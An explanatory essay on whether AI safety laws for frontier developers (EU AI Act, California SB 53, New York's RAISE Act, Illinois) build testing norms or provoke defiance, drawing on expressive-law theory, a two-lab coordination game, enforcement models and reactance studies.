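# When safety rules for AI developers provoke defiance instead of compliance

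## What counts as defying an AI safety rule

AI safety rules are laws and official codes that set out what developers must do to keep their AI models from causing serious harm. The European Union's duties for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, have applied since August 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws for the most powerful models. Developers have responded to these rules in very different ways. In July 2025 Meta announced that it would not sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and its chief of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025). Thirteen months later OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a safety law the company had opposed (Constantin, 2026).

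A law can change conduct by means other than its penalties, so anyone drafting a rule has reason to care about such reactions. An expressive effect is a change in conduct that comes from what a law says or signals, apart from its penalties. A norm is a shared belief within a group about what its members do and ought to do. Reactance is the urge to restore a freedom that a person feels is threatened or lost. A testing law could have an expressive effect through a norm by leading AI researchers to regard releasing an untested model as shabby work. If the same law makes them feel pushed around and they start to see skipping the tests as a sign of independence, reactance is working against that effect. Reactance is a concept about individual people, and whether a company shows anything like it is a separate question.

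### Six responses to one rule

A hypothetical state law requires developers to test every large model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and to publish the results before release. Halden, an invented company, has a large model nearly ready for release. The company could respond in any of the following ways.

- Compliance: Halden runs the tests, finds a weakness, fixes it and publishes what it found.
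- Symbolic compliance, which means producing the documents and procedures a rule asks for while conduct stays the same: Halden appoints a safety committee and publishes a forty-page report on tests that no model could fail.
- Avoidance, or arranging one's conduct so that a rule does not apply, without breaking it: Halden ends the training run just below the size at which the duty begins.
- Lawful contest: Halden lobbies for repeal and asks a court to strike the law down, and runs the tests in the meantime.
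- Quiet violation: Halden skips the tests, releases the model and hopes that nobody asks.
- Defiance, the open refusal of a rule or of the authority behind it, usually with a public justification: Halden releases the model untested, and its chief executive posts that no government has any business licensing research.

Real conduct will often fit two of these at once. A company that sues and refuses to test while the case runs is both contesting the law and defying it. Symbolic compliance can also turn into quiet violation, depending on the wording of the law. SB 53 requires large developers to write their own safety frameworks and makes it a violation to depart from them (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). If Halden runs feeble tests, it has broken the law if it promised serious ones in its framework, but it may have complied if it promised very little.

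A rule backfires when it causes developers to do more of what it discourages. Most of the six responses give little evidence that this happened. Symbolic compliance leaves conduct unchanged, so the rule has failed but hasn't made the models more dangerous. Developers usually avoid a rule to save money rather than out of resentment. Tests are expensive, and Halden could tell from the threshold where it could save on them. Lobbying and litigation are ordinary dealings between companies and governments. The AI Act even lets a provider contest the classification of a model as a systemic risk by sending its arguments to the Commission, under the procedure in the European Commission's *Article 52*.

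A company's opposition to a bill doesn't reliably predict what it will do once the bill is law, as OpenAI's change of position on SB 53 suggests. Asking for a stricter law doesn't prove that a company's norms have changed either, because costly requirements can protect an established developer from smaller rivals. An AI executive made this point in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

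Breaking a rule quietly may even be a sign that the norm still holds. Halden may hide the missing tests because it expects customers, staff and other developers to think badly of it. But it may also fear only the fine, and outsiders can't tell the two motives apart.

Of the six responses, defiance is the most likely to accompany a rule that backfired, because an open refusal gives other developers an example to follow and a reason to do so. But defiance alone is weak evidence that a rule backfired. If Halden never tested its models, it is behaving as it did before and has only added a public refusal. Stronger evidence would be a developer that had tested voluntarily for years and stopped in protest when the law came in.

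Meta's refusal raises a different difficulty, because the code it declined to sign is a "voluntary framework" (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach*, 2025) intended to help companies follow the AI Act. The Act's binding duties apply to Meta whether or not it signs, so Meta turned down one way of meeting them and has to find another. It defied the code openly and gave reasons, but broke no law by doing so. The refusal alone does not show whether Meta tests its models or reports incidents. By contrast, since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider solely for ignoring a formal request for information, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

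### Four kinds of rule

Most rules for powerful models begin with a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. Training compute is the total number of FLOPs, or arithmetic operations, used to train a model. The threshold only determines which developers must meet the rule's requirements.

Article 51, as reproduced in DATUREX's *Classification of general-purpose AI models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, sets the EU's threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. The law presumes that a model above this threshold has "high impact capabilities" and treats it as a systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model this way by its own decision. A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the threshold.

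California and New York set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP, and count the compute used for later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. A model that took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train would fall under the EU's presumption but outside both state laws. Both states also limit their heavier duties to a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

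This second test gives an odd result for a start-up with $40 million in revenue and a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. The start-up must publish a basic report on the model and notify the state of serious incidents, but the civil penalties in both statutes apply only to large frontier developers, so if it obeys, it isn't because of those penalties.

A release restriction forbids, delays or limits making a model available. None of these three laws contains a general ban on releasing frontier models. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work, but these bans apply to particular uses and kinds of system. Since August 2026, the Commission has also had the power to restrict a model's access to the EU market. New York's closest equivalent is a filing condition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education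 (RAISE) Act*, which bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement and payment of their share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and need not address whether the model is safe.

Mandated evaluation is a legal duty to test a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour. The clearest example is in the EU AI Act. *Article 55* requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them by standardised methods and carry out adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. *Recital 114* adds that this should happen in particular before the model first goes on the market, and that the testing may be internal or independent.

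California and New York regulate testing indirectly, leaving the choice of tests to the developer. A large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it looks for catastrophic capabilities and what it does when it finds them. It must then follow that framework and publish a summary of the results with each new model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims.

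All three laws rely heavily on disclosure duties, which require a developer to publish information or send it to an authority. In the EU, every provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation and publish a summary of its training content, and providers of models with systemic risk must also report incidents, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours in either state if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

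The table gives the position on 5 December 2026.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP; the provider can argue against the classification | 10²⁶ FLOP; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Same as California |
| Release restriction | No general ban on frontier models; the Commission can restrict market access | None | Filing condition for large frontier developers |
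| Mandated evaluation | Yes, including adversarial testing | Only through the developer's own framework | Only through the developer's own framework |
| Disclosure duty | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Status | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Older accounts of the New York law can mislead because the law has since been amended. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment added the revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

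Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law modelled on the other two states'. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it is the first of the three to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins put the start of that duty at January 2028. The auditor checks whether the company complies with the Act, which is different from testing a model. California may go further than any of the three laws. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out proposals for safety standards written by the state, compulsory independent testing and a power to order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency. In November 2026 these were recommendations and not yet law.

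### Who is governed

These rules are mainly for frontier developers, which are companies that train models at or near the highest current level of ability. California and New York laws define the term by training compute instead. Under those laws, a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP, regardless of how capable the model turns out to be.

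Open-weight developers publish a model's trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Some of them also work at the frontier, but OpenAI's chief of global affairs, Lehane (2026), argues in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that most open models compete on cost, control and speed instead, and that frontier safety law should be kept separate from policy on open weights. A release restriction affects open-weight developers more than a company that runs its model on its own servers. The company can limit or withdraw access later, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

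The statutes treat open release differently. California and New York count it as deployment, because their definition includes making a model available for modification or copying, and an open-weight developer above the threshold must file the same reports as any other. The EU is more lenient on documentation. Hogan Lovells' *The EU AI Act* (2024) lists an exception for free open-source models to two of the documentation duties, but none to model evaluation, risk mitigation or incident reporting.

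Researchers at both kinds of company have few of these duties themselves, because the law places them on the employer. Yet any norm about testing depends largely on these researchers, who choose the tests, decide how hard to push the model and know when a published report makes it look better than it is. SB 53 protects those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The company may not retaliate against them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act to the Attorney General or a federal authority. The final New York Act has no such protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, so a quiet violation there may be more likely to go unreported.

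Researchers and their employers can also disagree about a rule. Halden's chief executive might denounce the testing law in public while the company's staff keep running the tests because they think competent people test their models. Conversely, a company might praise the law in its press releases while its research team considers the tests a nuisance and does the minimum.

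## Working out whether a rule can change developers' norms

Halden might run the tests that the state requires even if the law carried no penalty, because its managers expect rivals to start testing, its researchers discover that their peers disapprove of untested releases, or the company fears looking careless. These would all be expressive effects of the law. *Law and Norms* (Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger, 2021) traces the phrase "expressive function of law" to a 1996 work by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein.

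The studies below looked at students, drivers, taxpayers and members of the public, but none looked at AI developers. They show the conditions under which a law can change a norm, but a drafter still has to find out whether those conditions hold among developers.

### Three routes that need no penalty

A law can coordinate people by changing what they expect others to do, an idea the legal scholar Richard McAdams set out in a 2015 book. Nadler's *Expressive Law, Social Norms, and Social Groups* summarises it with the example of a "No Smoking" rule. Non-smokers become more willing to confront anyone who lights up, and smokers expect this and hold back. A testing law might work the same way if customers began to ask for test results and developers, expecting this, had them ready.

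McAdams's other route works through information. Drivers can infer from a seatbelt law that legislators have looked at the risks and think belts are worthwhile, and that most other people approve of belts. Learning what others approve of matters most when people have misjudged one another's views. Nadler recounts in *Expressive law and social norms* that some white people in the American South of the mid-twentieth century privately doubted racial segregation but kept quiet because they thought public support for it was very strong. AI researchers would be in a similar position if many of them disliked rushed releases but each assumed that colleagues didn't mind.

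A law can also change what people infer about someone from an act. Roy (2025), in *Can Laws Send the Right Message*, repeats an example from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig about duelling in France. A man who refused a duel looked like a coward, but once the law prohibited duelling, he could cite the law and keep his reputation. At Halden, a researcher who asks for two more weeks of testing may look timid today, but under a testing law she would be asking the company to do its duty.

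Some people also think they should obey the law whatever its content, so they come to see an act as wrong once it is illegal. Lane and colleagues associate this view with the legal scholar Robert Cooter. Roy doubts that lawmakers can rely on this belief, and points to surveys in Ghana, El Salvador and parts of Philadelphia where people felt little obligation to comply.

Nadler's main objection to McAdams is that people care more about what their own group thinks than about what the public thinks. In Turkey, where seatbelts are compulsory, drivers were more likely to wear one if they believed that people important to them approved of belts, but no more likely if they believed that belts save lives. American tobacco laws helped to change attitudes to smoking, which was common in many groups. Gun laws have had much less influence on people for whom hunting is part of family life, because they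 see these laws as an attack on their group.

Group membership could divide AI developers too. Two engineers working on the same model may want the approval of different people if one came from safety research and the other made her name in open-source software. If open-source programmers see the testing law as a favour to the largest companies, the open-source engineer is unlikely to treat it as a guide to good work, even if most voters support it.

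Lawmakers sometimes respond to this problem by dropping the message that people should behave differently. Most American proposals to tax sugary drinks failed, partly because people resented being steered towards healthier choices. Philadelphia passed one in 2016 after its mayor presented it as a way to pay for nursery education. The council halved the proposed rate to 1.5 cents an ounce and extended the tax to diet drinks, which removed most of its link to health. Lawmakers could similarly pass an AI rule by presenting it as a plain administrative requirement, but then developers would have little reason to think differently about testing.

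### A coordination game with two labs

Suppose Halden and one rival each decide whether to test, without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs are in invented units that combine profit and reputation.

| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Halden tests | 4 each | Halden 0, rival 3 |
| Halden skips | Halden 3, rival 0 | 2 each |

Both labs do best if both test, perhaps because customers then trust the whole industry. If only one tests, it releases its model late and loses customers to the other. It is stable for both labs to test or for both to skip testing, because in either case neither lab gains by switching alone.

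Let p be Halden's estimate of the chance that the rival will test. Testing gives Halden an average of 4p. Skipping gives it an average of 3p + 2(1 − p), which simplifies to p + 2. Testing is therefore better when 4p is greater than p + 2, which means p is above two-thirds.

If Halden puts the chance that its rival will test at one half, testing is worth 2 and skipping is worth 2.5, so it skips. The rival reasons the same way, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 4. Suppose the state then announces that it expects both labs to test, with no penalty for refusing. If the announcement raises Halden's estimate to 0.8, testing is worth 3.2 and skipping is worth 2.8, so Halden tests even though the payoffs haven't changed.

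The announcement has to be public, because Halden must believe that the rival has heard it and expects Halden to act on it. In *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*, McAdams calls an outcome that stands out in this way a focal point, and he counts publicity among law's advantages in creating one. A private letter to each company would be less effective. So would a weak announcement, because an estimate that rises only from 0.5 to 0.6 changes nothing.

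A larger industry is harder to coordinate. Suppose Halden has four rivals and benefits from testing only if all of them test too. If Halden thinks each rival is 90 per cent likely to test, and that they decide independently, the chance that all four test is about 66 per cent. Halden skips testing because that is just under the two-thirds chance it needs.

The effect disappears if skipping is better whatever the rival does, because an announcement can then change Halden's expectations without changing its choice. If being first to market is worth more, for example, a lab that skips while the other tests might get 5 instead of 3. Skipping is then worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 3p + 2, which is greater than 4p for every possible value of p. Even if Halden is certain that the rival will test, it gets 5 by skipping and 4 by testing.

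A penalty can restore the coordination game. If the expected penalty for skipping is 1.5, the value of skipping falls to 3p + 0.5, and testing is the better choice once p is above one half. This penalty alone would not make Halden test if it expected the rival to skip, so the public announcement matters again. With an expected penalty above 2, Halden would test whatever it expected the rival to do, and the state would not need the announcement.

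Laboratory experiments support the idea that a message alone can coordinate people. In *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, McAdams and Nadler (2003) used a game called Hawk/Dove, in which two players each choose to insist or yield. Each player does best by insisting while the other yields, and the worst result comes when both insist. The players received a message that highlighted one of the two stable outcomes but didn't change the payoffs. They tended to reach that outcome, even when they knew a random mechanical process had picked the message. A message from another participant worked significantly better than a random one only when that participant had earned the role on merit.

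In *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, McAdams and Nadler ran two more experiments that kept sanctions and legitimacy constant, and they argue that law can influence people simply by making one outcome salient. But in Hawk/Dove, a player who expects the other to insist is better off yielding, so believing the message is enough reason to follow it. In the testing game, Halden also has to trust its rival enough to risk being the only lab that tests, and these experiments don't show how strong a message that would take.

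### What developers infer from a strict or lenient law

Information and reputation come together in a mathematical model by the economists Bénabou and Tirole (2025), in *Laws and Norms*. Each person in the model chooses whether to do something that benefits others. The person acts if

v × e − c + y + Δ

is at least zero. Here v is how much the person cares about doing good, e is how much the act matters, c is its cost, and y is any reward for acting or penalty avoided. The last term, Δ, is the gain in reputation. It depends on the difference between what observers think of people who act and what they think of people who don't.

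A hypothetical industry of ten developers shows how Δ behaves. Each developer's concern for safety is scored from 1 to 5. One developer scores 1, two score 2, four score 3, two score 4 and one scores 5. Observers know this distribution but not each developer's score, and they assume that the most concerned developers test first.

| Developers that test | Average score of those that test | Average score of those that skip | Difference |
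|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 3 of 10 | 4.3 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 7 of 10 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 9 of 10 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 |

When only one developer tests, it earns a lot of honour and the others suffer little stigma. When all but one test, testing earns hardly any honour, but the one that skips looks very bad. Reputation matters least when testing and skipping are both common, because observers learn little from either choice. Bénabou and Tirole conclude that material incentives should be strongest in that case.

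A penalty's effect also depends on whether the incentive to test grows or shrinks as more developers test. When the number of testers rises from seven to nine, the remaining developers come under more pressure to test, so a small penalty can have a large effect. A penalty achieves less than it would otherwise when the number rises from one to three, because each new tester makes testing less of a distinction.

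Bénabou and Tirole then suppose that the lawmaker knows something the public doesn't, and that people try to infer it from the size of the reward or penalty. Developers could take a heavy penalty for skipping tests as a sign that many of their rivals skip them, which would weaken the stigma. A lawmaker who knows that nearly everyone tests therefore does better with a lighter penalty than would otherwise be best, so that developers conclude that only a disreputable company would skip tests.

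Developers could also take a heavy penalty as a sign that untested AI models are more dangerous than they had realised. If the lawmaker's extra knowledge is about this danger, then under the model the law should be tougher than usual, because people who care about the consequences will try harder of their own accord.

Only some messages of this kind are believable. In the model, the lawmaker pays a reward to everyone who complies, so cutting the reward saves the most where compliance is high. People can therefore reasonably take a small reward as a sign of high compliance. This reasoning fails for acts so rare that doing them sets people apart. If only one or two developers test, the lawmaker cannot use a lenient law to convince the others that the industry cares more than they thought. The lawmaker also cannot use the law to show how closely people watch one another, because every lawmaker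 would like to claim that people do. And if incentives cost the lawmaker nothing, the lawmaker has no reason to adjust them to send a message.

The assumption that the lawmaker knows more is weak for frontier AI. Halden knows its own model much better than the legislature does. But a regulator that receives confidential incident reports from every developer could know how often other companies' models fail, which Halden doesn't know. Developers would probably learn more from a testing law passed after two years of such reports than from one passed before they began.

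Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment by Galbiati, Schlag and van der Weele that fits their account of bad news. Pairs of players did better if both made an effort. Effort rose when the experimenters imposed a penalty for shirking. But when a well-meaning third party chose the penalty after watching an earlier round, players who had worked hard inferred that their partner had not and cut their own effort. Fines can also weaken a norm in other ways, which matter when choosing penalties.

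British tax records show how long damage to a norm can last. Besley, Jensen and Persson tracked local tax evasion in England and Wales from 1980 to 2009. Evasion was about 3 per cent before the government introduced an unpopular poll tax in 1990, and it then rose to about 15 per cent. The government went back to a property-based tax in 1993, but evasion was still above its old level in 2009.

### Why a rule far from current practice loses its enforcers

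A regulator rarely sees a weak safety test firsthand, so it depends on people who do. In *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws*, Acemoglu and Jackson (2017) build a model based on this dependence. They cite a 2014 survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners in which tips accounted for 42.2 per cent of initial fraud detections, management reviews for 16.0 per cent and law enforcement for 2.2 per cent.

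In their model, each person or firm chooses how far to engage in some harmful behaviour and then has to work with a randomly chosen partner. The work is harder when the two behave differently, and each suffers from the other's harmful behaviour. The law sets a ceiling on that behaviour. Officials notice a breach with some fixed probability. If they miss it, the partner can report it, but only if the partner is within the law, because the investigation would cover them both. Anyone caught pays a fine and has to come down to the ceiling.

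Suppose inspectors notice 10 per cent of breaches, and 80 per cent of partners obey the law and would report a breach. The chance of detection is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82 per cent. If only 10 per cent of partners obey, the chance falls to 19 per cent. With a fine of $1 million, New York's maximum for a first violation, the expected penalty drops from $820,000 to $190,000 under the same statute and the same inspectors. Each firm that starts to break the law also removes a possible reporter, which makes it safer for the next firm to break it.

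The same law can therefore lead to full compliance or to widespread breach. Acemoglu and Jackson show that both outcomes are possible when the fine is below a critical level, and that everyone complies when it is above that level. Increases that leave the fine below the critical level reduce the number of firms that break the law, but those that still break it do so by more, because they now expect to find partners who are further outside the law.

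Acemoglu and Jackson study change over time by having each generation deal with the one before it. For example, established developers might all run light tests when a new law suddenly requires much heavier ones from newcomers. The established firms are exempt, so they could report newcomers without risk. But a newcomer forced to meet the new standard would be an awkward partner for a firm used to light tests, so the established firms keep quiet. Newcomers foresee this, and all of them break the law in the first period. Some later generations comply, but the industry ends up with the lowest level of compliance that the law allows for.

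If lawmakers instead tighten the rule in small steps, the industry reaches the same strict standard without a period of lawbreaking. Each step is close enough to current practice for newcomers to comply, and their compliance brings current practice closer to the next step. Acemoglu and Jackson prove that gradual and abrupt tightening differ in this way when official enforcement is weak and people care a great deal about fitting in with their partners.

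Halden's closest equivalents to partners are its outside evaluators, its cloud provider, its business customers and its own staff. They match only loosely, but some of the reasoning still applies. An employee who signed off a weak test may fear that a report would expose her as well. In the model, an amnesty for those who come forward greatly increases reporting, and rewards help too. The model leaves out the separate risk of retaliation, from which California protects some safety staff and New York does not. Jackson told Stanford News (2014) that it is "very hard to de-stigmatize whistleblowing".

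The model also gives a reason not to attach an extreme rule to a moderate one. If a second law is so strict that most firms break it, those firms can no longer report breaches of the first without inviting an investigation of themselves. A release restriction that most developers ignored could therefore weaken a testing requirement they had been willing to follow.

American state laws on frontier models have so far grown stricter in steps, from frameworks that developers write themselves in California to annual audits in Illinois. But the theoretical model assumes that lawmakers can wait to tighten the rules, so it leaves out a risk of the gradual approach. A dangerous open-weight model released during the lenient early stage would stay in circulation after the rules became strict.

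Sudden changes can also succeed. Acemoglu and Jackson give the example of civil rights law in the American South, where federal enforcement fundamentally changed norms on race within a fairly short time. A drafter who wants a large, sudden change should plan for much stronger official enforcement, since few insiders will report violations at first.

### Experiments on legal limits and a law with little effect

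It is hard to show that a law caused a norm, because growing disapproval often leads to the law. Lane and colleagues avoided this problem by studying legal limits. Driving with a blood alcohol level of 0.079 per cent is practically the same act as driving with 0.081 per cent, but where the limit is 0.08, only the second is a crime. If people judge the two very differently, the law is the likely reason.

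The researchers wrote short stories about five kinds of conduct: sex with minors, selling alcohol to minors, bringing undeclared cash into a country, drink-driving and speeding. Each participant read versions in which the behaviour was just inside or just outside the legal limit and rated how socially acceptable it was. The researchers paid participants for matching others' answers, in order to measure the norm rather than private opinion.

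Among 1,248 participants in Britain, acceptability dropped sharply at the legal limit for the offences involving minors and for undeclared cash. The drop was weaker or absent for drink-driving and speeding. In follow-up experiments with another 4,569 people, cut-offs with no legal meaning produced no drop, and the main results also held in China. People also judged someone just over the limit to be less honest and trustworthy than someone just under it, which supports the idea that a law can change what an act says about a person.

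The published version, Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2023), covers about 7,000 people in Britain, the United States and China and reaches the same general conclusion. *Equal before the (expressive power of) law?* (Goerges, Lane and colleagues, 2023), which reports a further experiment with around 4,000 people, also found that laws shift norms, with little difference by gender or race.

The experiments provide strong evidence about what people consider acceptable, but they did not measure what anyone went on to do. The findings are relevant to AI because a compute threshold also separates nearly identical acts. A model trained with 1.01 × 10²⁶ FLOP is hardly more dangerous than one trained with 0.99 × 10²⁶, yet releasing the larger one untested might come to look much worse. Lane and colleagues suggest that the effect is stronger when people see the offence as intentional and think the authorities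 can detect it. Developers plan large training runs, so few people would believe that a company had crossed the threshold by accident. It is less clear whether outsiders could detect it. The threshold could also make it respectable to release an untested model just below it.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is more mixed. Galbiati and colleagues surveyed people in Britain before and after the government introduced a Covid-19 lockdown. According to Bénabou and Tirole's summary, many more respondents believed afterwards that most others approved of social distancing. This change in belief, more than the weak enforcement, was associated with people moving about less.

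India outlawed dowries, the payments a bride's family makes to the groom's, in the 1960s. Roy reports that the practice has changed little since, even though it is expensive for the families who pay. By contrast, a 2015 South Korean anti-corruption law soon reduced spending on lavish gifts to officials and teachers, although it was hard to enforce in private. Roy attributes the difference partly to a stronger expectation in South Korea that people follow the law, and partly to the role of family and community in deciding what is acceptable in a marriage.

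These are comparisons between countries, so other differences could explain the results. Roy's account still suggests two conditions for a drafter to check: people must know the law better than they know what those around them do, and they must care about the opinion of the public the law represents. A 2008 German survey found that fewer than half of respondents had heard of a workplace harassment law passed two years earlier. In Britain, employees who said they knew the law on sexual harassment filled in the details from what they saw at work.

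Engineers at an AI company could make a similar mistake. Halden's lawyers will know the testing law in detail, but its engineers may assume that the law requires whatever the company did for its last model. Roy also warns that a failed law does harm. If developers see one safety rule openly ignored, they have less reason to expect others to comply with the next.

### Questions about developers' existing norms

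A drafter can investigate most of these conditions before choosing any wording. They could anonymously survey researchers at several companies about what they do, what they approve of and what they think others do. They could also use Lane and colleagues' method and pay respondents for guessing how their peers would judge particular releases. The questions below are the most likely to change the draft.

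- How many developers already run serious tests, and how many do the others think do so? If most test but believe that their rivals don't, publishing the true figure may help before any law does. If most skip, publishing that figure would make skipping look normal. A regulator that publishes only good news will lose the benefit, because developers will learn to treat its silence as bad news.
- Would a company gain by skipping the tests even if every rival ran them? If so, an announcement won't be enough and the rule needs a penalty. Product managers are likely to know what a month's delay costs.
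- Whose respect do the people who design the tests want? A statement from senior researchers in the same field may influence them more than a speech by a governor, and open-weight developers may listen to different people from those at closed companies.
- What could developers learn from the rule that they don't already know? If the regulator has evidence of unexpected dangers, a strict rule can convey it. If developers think they understand the risks better than the regulator does, they will probably see the same rule as a sign of ignorance or politics.
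- Who would see a breach, and what would happen to them if they reported it? The answer may be two or three employees who approved the tests themselves, in which case the draft needs an amnesty as well as protection from retaliation.
- How many developers would comply on the first day without changing anything? If the answer is almost none, the drafter can introduce the requirement in stages or budget for many more inspections.
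- Is there any settled practice at all? Few engineers have strong feelings about whether to report an incident within 72 hours or 15 days, and most will simply want to know the right procedure. A clear rule can create a norm there fairly easily, provided that the people who handle incidents have heard of it.

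## Working out whether a rule will provoke resistance

A testing law that could create a norm can also make people want to resist the law. Halden's researchers might already test their models carefully and still resent a state that orders them to. The psychologist Jack Brehm explained such resentment in 1966 with his theory of reactance. The evidence below comes mostly from students and members of the public, with some from nursing homes and none from AI developers. A drafter can use it to find the parts of a rule most likely to provoke resistance, but not to forecast how many companies will refuse to comply.

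### Four steps from a freedom to its restoration

*Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026) divides reactance into four steps: a person has a freedom, something threatens or removes it, the person feels an urge to get it back, and the person acts on that urge.

In this theory, a freedom is something people know they can do and feel able to do. An engineer who has always decided for herself when a model is ready has this freedom, while a colleague who has only ever worked under a testing law may not. A freedom can also involve something people expect to do later, so a limit on training runs larger than any so far could still anger those who expected to attempt them.

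Reactance can arise when a ban removes a freedom or when pressure threatens one. Even a favour can provoke it if there is pressure to return the favour. A voluntary code could also provoke reactance if companies feel they have no real choice about signing.

The urge to resist is stronger when the threat is more severe and when people think someone is trying to persuade them. Brehm also expected it to be stronger when nothing else would meet the same need, and later work added that it is stronger when a larger share of a person's freedoms is under threat, but researchers have tested either idea very little. Confidence seems to matter as well. Rosenberg and Siegel found the most reactance among people who had felt safe and certain before they read a controlling message. People who had felt uncertain reacted to it no more than to a supportive one. By that reasoning, a law requiring testing would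 annoy a confident company more than one that had just had a serious incident.

The most direct way to restore a freedom is to do more of what a message or rule discourages because it was discouraged, which is called the boomerang effect. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of American college students who drank more after the drinking age rose from 18 to 21 and they could no longer drink legally. People can also encourage others to do the forbidden thing, value it more, or turn hostile towards whoever restricted it. If they keep failing to get the freedom back, they may give up and stop feeling reactance.

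At Halden, only the boomerang effect would make the company's own models more dangerous. A researcher who mocks the regulator online and then runs the tests has restored some of her freedom without doing much harm to safety. But if she also cheers on a rival that skips the tests, she weakens the norm that the law was supposed to build.

A drafter may be able to offer people another way to get what they want. Schumpe and Leander (2025) argue in *Rebels for a reason* that a forbidden act becomes less attractive when something else serves the same goal. They describe an experiment in which people who crave excitement became less willing to support political violence after learning of a peaceful but exciting way to advance their cause. If Halden's researchers mainly want outsiders to use their model early, the law could allow a limited release to vetted users while the tests continue.

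### Miami's ban on phosphate detergents

Mazis (1975), in *Antipollution Measures and Psychological Reactance Theory*, looked for reactance to a real ban outside the laboratory. On 1 January 1972, the county that includes Miami prohibited the sale, possession and use of detergents containing phosphates, to reduce water pollution. Mazis compared 76 women in Miami with 45 in Tampa, which had no ban, using interviews held seven to nine weeks after the ban began. All the women had mainly used phosphate detergents during the previous six months.

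The Miami women rated phosphate detergents higher than the Tampa women did on all seven qualities in the questionnaire, including whiteness and stain removal. Their average rating was 8.6 on an 11-point scale, against 8.0 in Tampa, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. They were also less favourable to legal restrictions on phosphates. However, the new detergents may have cleaned less well, which would have made the old ones look better.

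A comparison within Miami deals with part of that problem. One large manufacturer quickly sold phosphate-free detergents under its existing brand names, but others took months, so 23 of the women could stay with their usual brand while 44 had to switch. Both groups were using a new product, but the switchers rated theirs 7.0 on average and the others 7.9. About 71 per cent of the switchers thought phosphate-free detergent cost more to use, compared with 30 per cent of the others.

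The two Miami groups rated the banned detergents almost identically, so the switchers' resentment appeared as dislike of the substitute rather than a stronger preference for the banned product. Mazis attributes the gap to reactance because ratings of the different phosphate-free brands did not differ significantly. Brand loyalty could still explain some of the gap.

Some residents hoarded phosphate detergent before the ban or smuggled it in from neighbouring counties. They may have preferred it all along, so their behaviour doesn't show a boomerang effect. The study gives better evidence that a ban can make people think less of whatever replaces the banned product. Halden's engineers might similarly judge a compulsory set of tests to be worse than their own, even if the two were equally good. They would have less to resent if the law let them keep their existing tools where those tools work.

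### How much forceful wording matters

Psychologists have studied wording more than most other causes of reactance, usually by comparing a message that uses words such as "must" with one that uses words such as "perhaps". *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) combines 33 studies from 2005 to 2024. Forceful language correlated at .20 with reactance, based on 53 results, and at .21 with anger, based on 28. If equal numbers of people read a forceful message and a mild one, roughly 58 per cent of those who read the forceful message would be angrier than the median for the whole sample, compared with 42 per cent of those who read the mild one.

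Angrier people were also harder to persuade, with a correlation of −.23 between anger and persuasion. Multiplying the two anger figures gives a rough estimate of how much forceful wording reduces persuasion by making people angry:

0.21 × −0.23 = −0.048, or about −.05

On the measure used earlier, about 48 per cent of people who read the forceful message would be more persuaded than the midpoint, compared with 52 per cent of those who read the mild one. Someone drafting a rule could easily miss a difference that small.

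The estimate is only a rough guide. The two correlations come from overlapping but different sets of results. The second doesn't prove that anger caused people to reject the message, since they may have become angry because they already disagreed with it. The calculation also leaves out any benefit from a command that makes a message clearer or more urgent, and it leaves out hostile thoughts, which forceful language also increased.

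An average can also hide large differences between groups. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combined 35 studies of health messages, with 10,658 participants in total. The results broadly fitted the theory but varied significantly between studies, and they differed by participants' age and gender and by type of sample. A few hundred specialists at AI companies could respond much more strongly than the average, or hardly at all.

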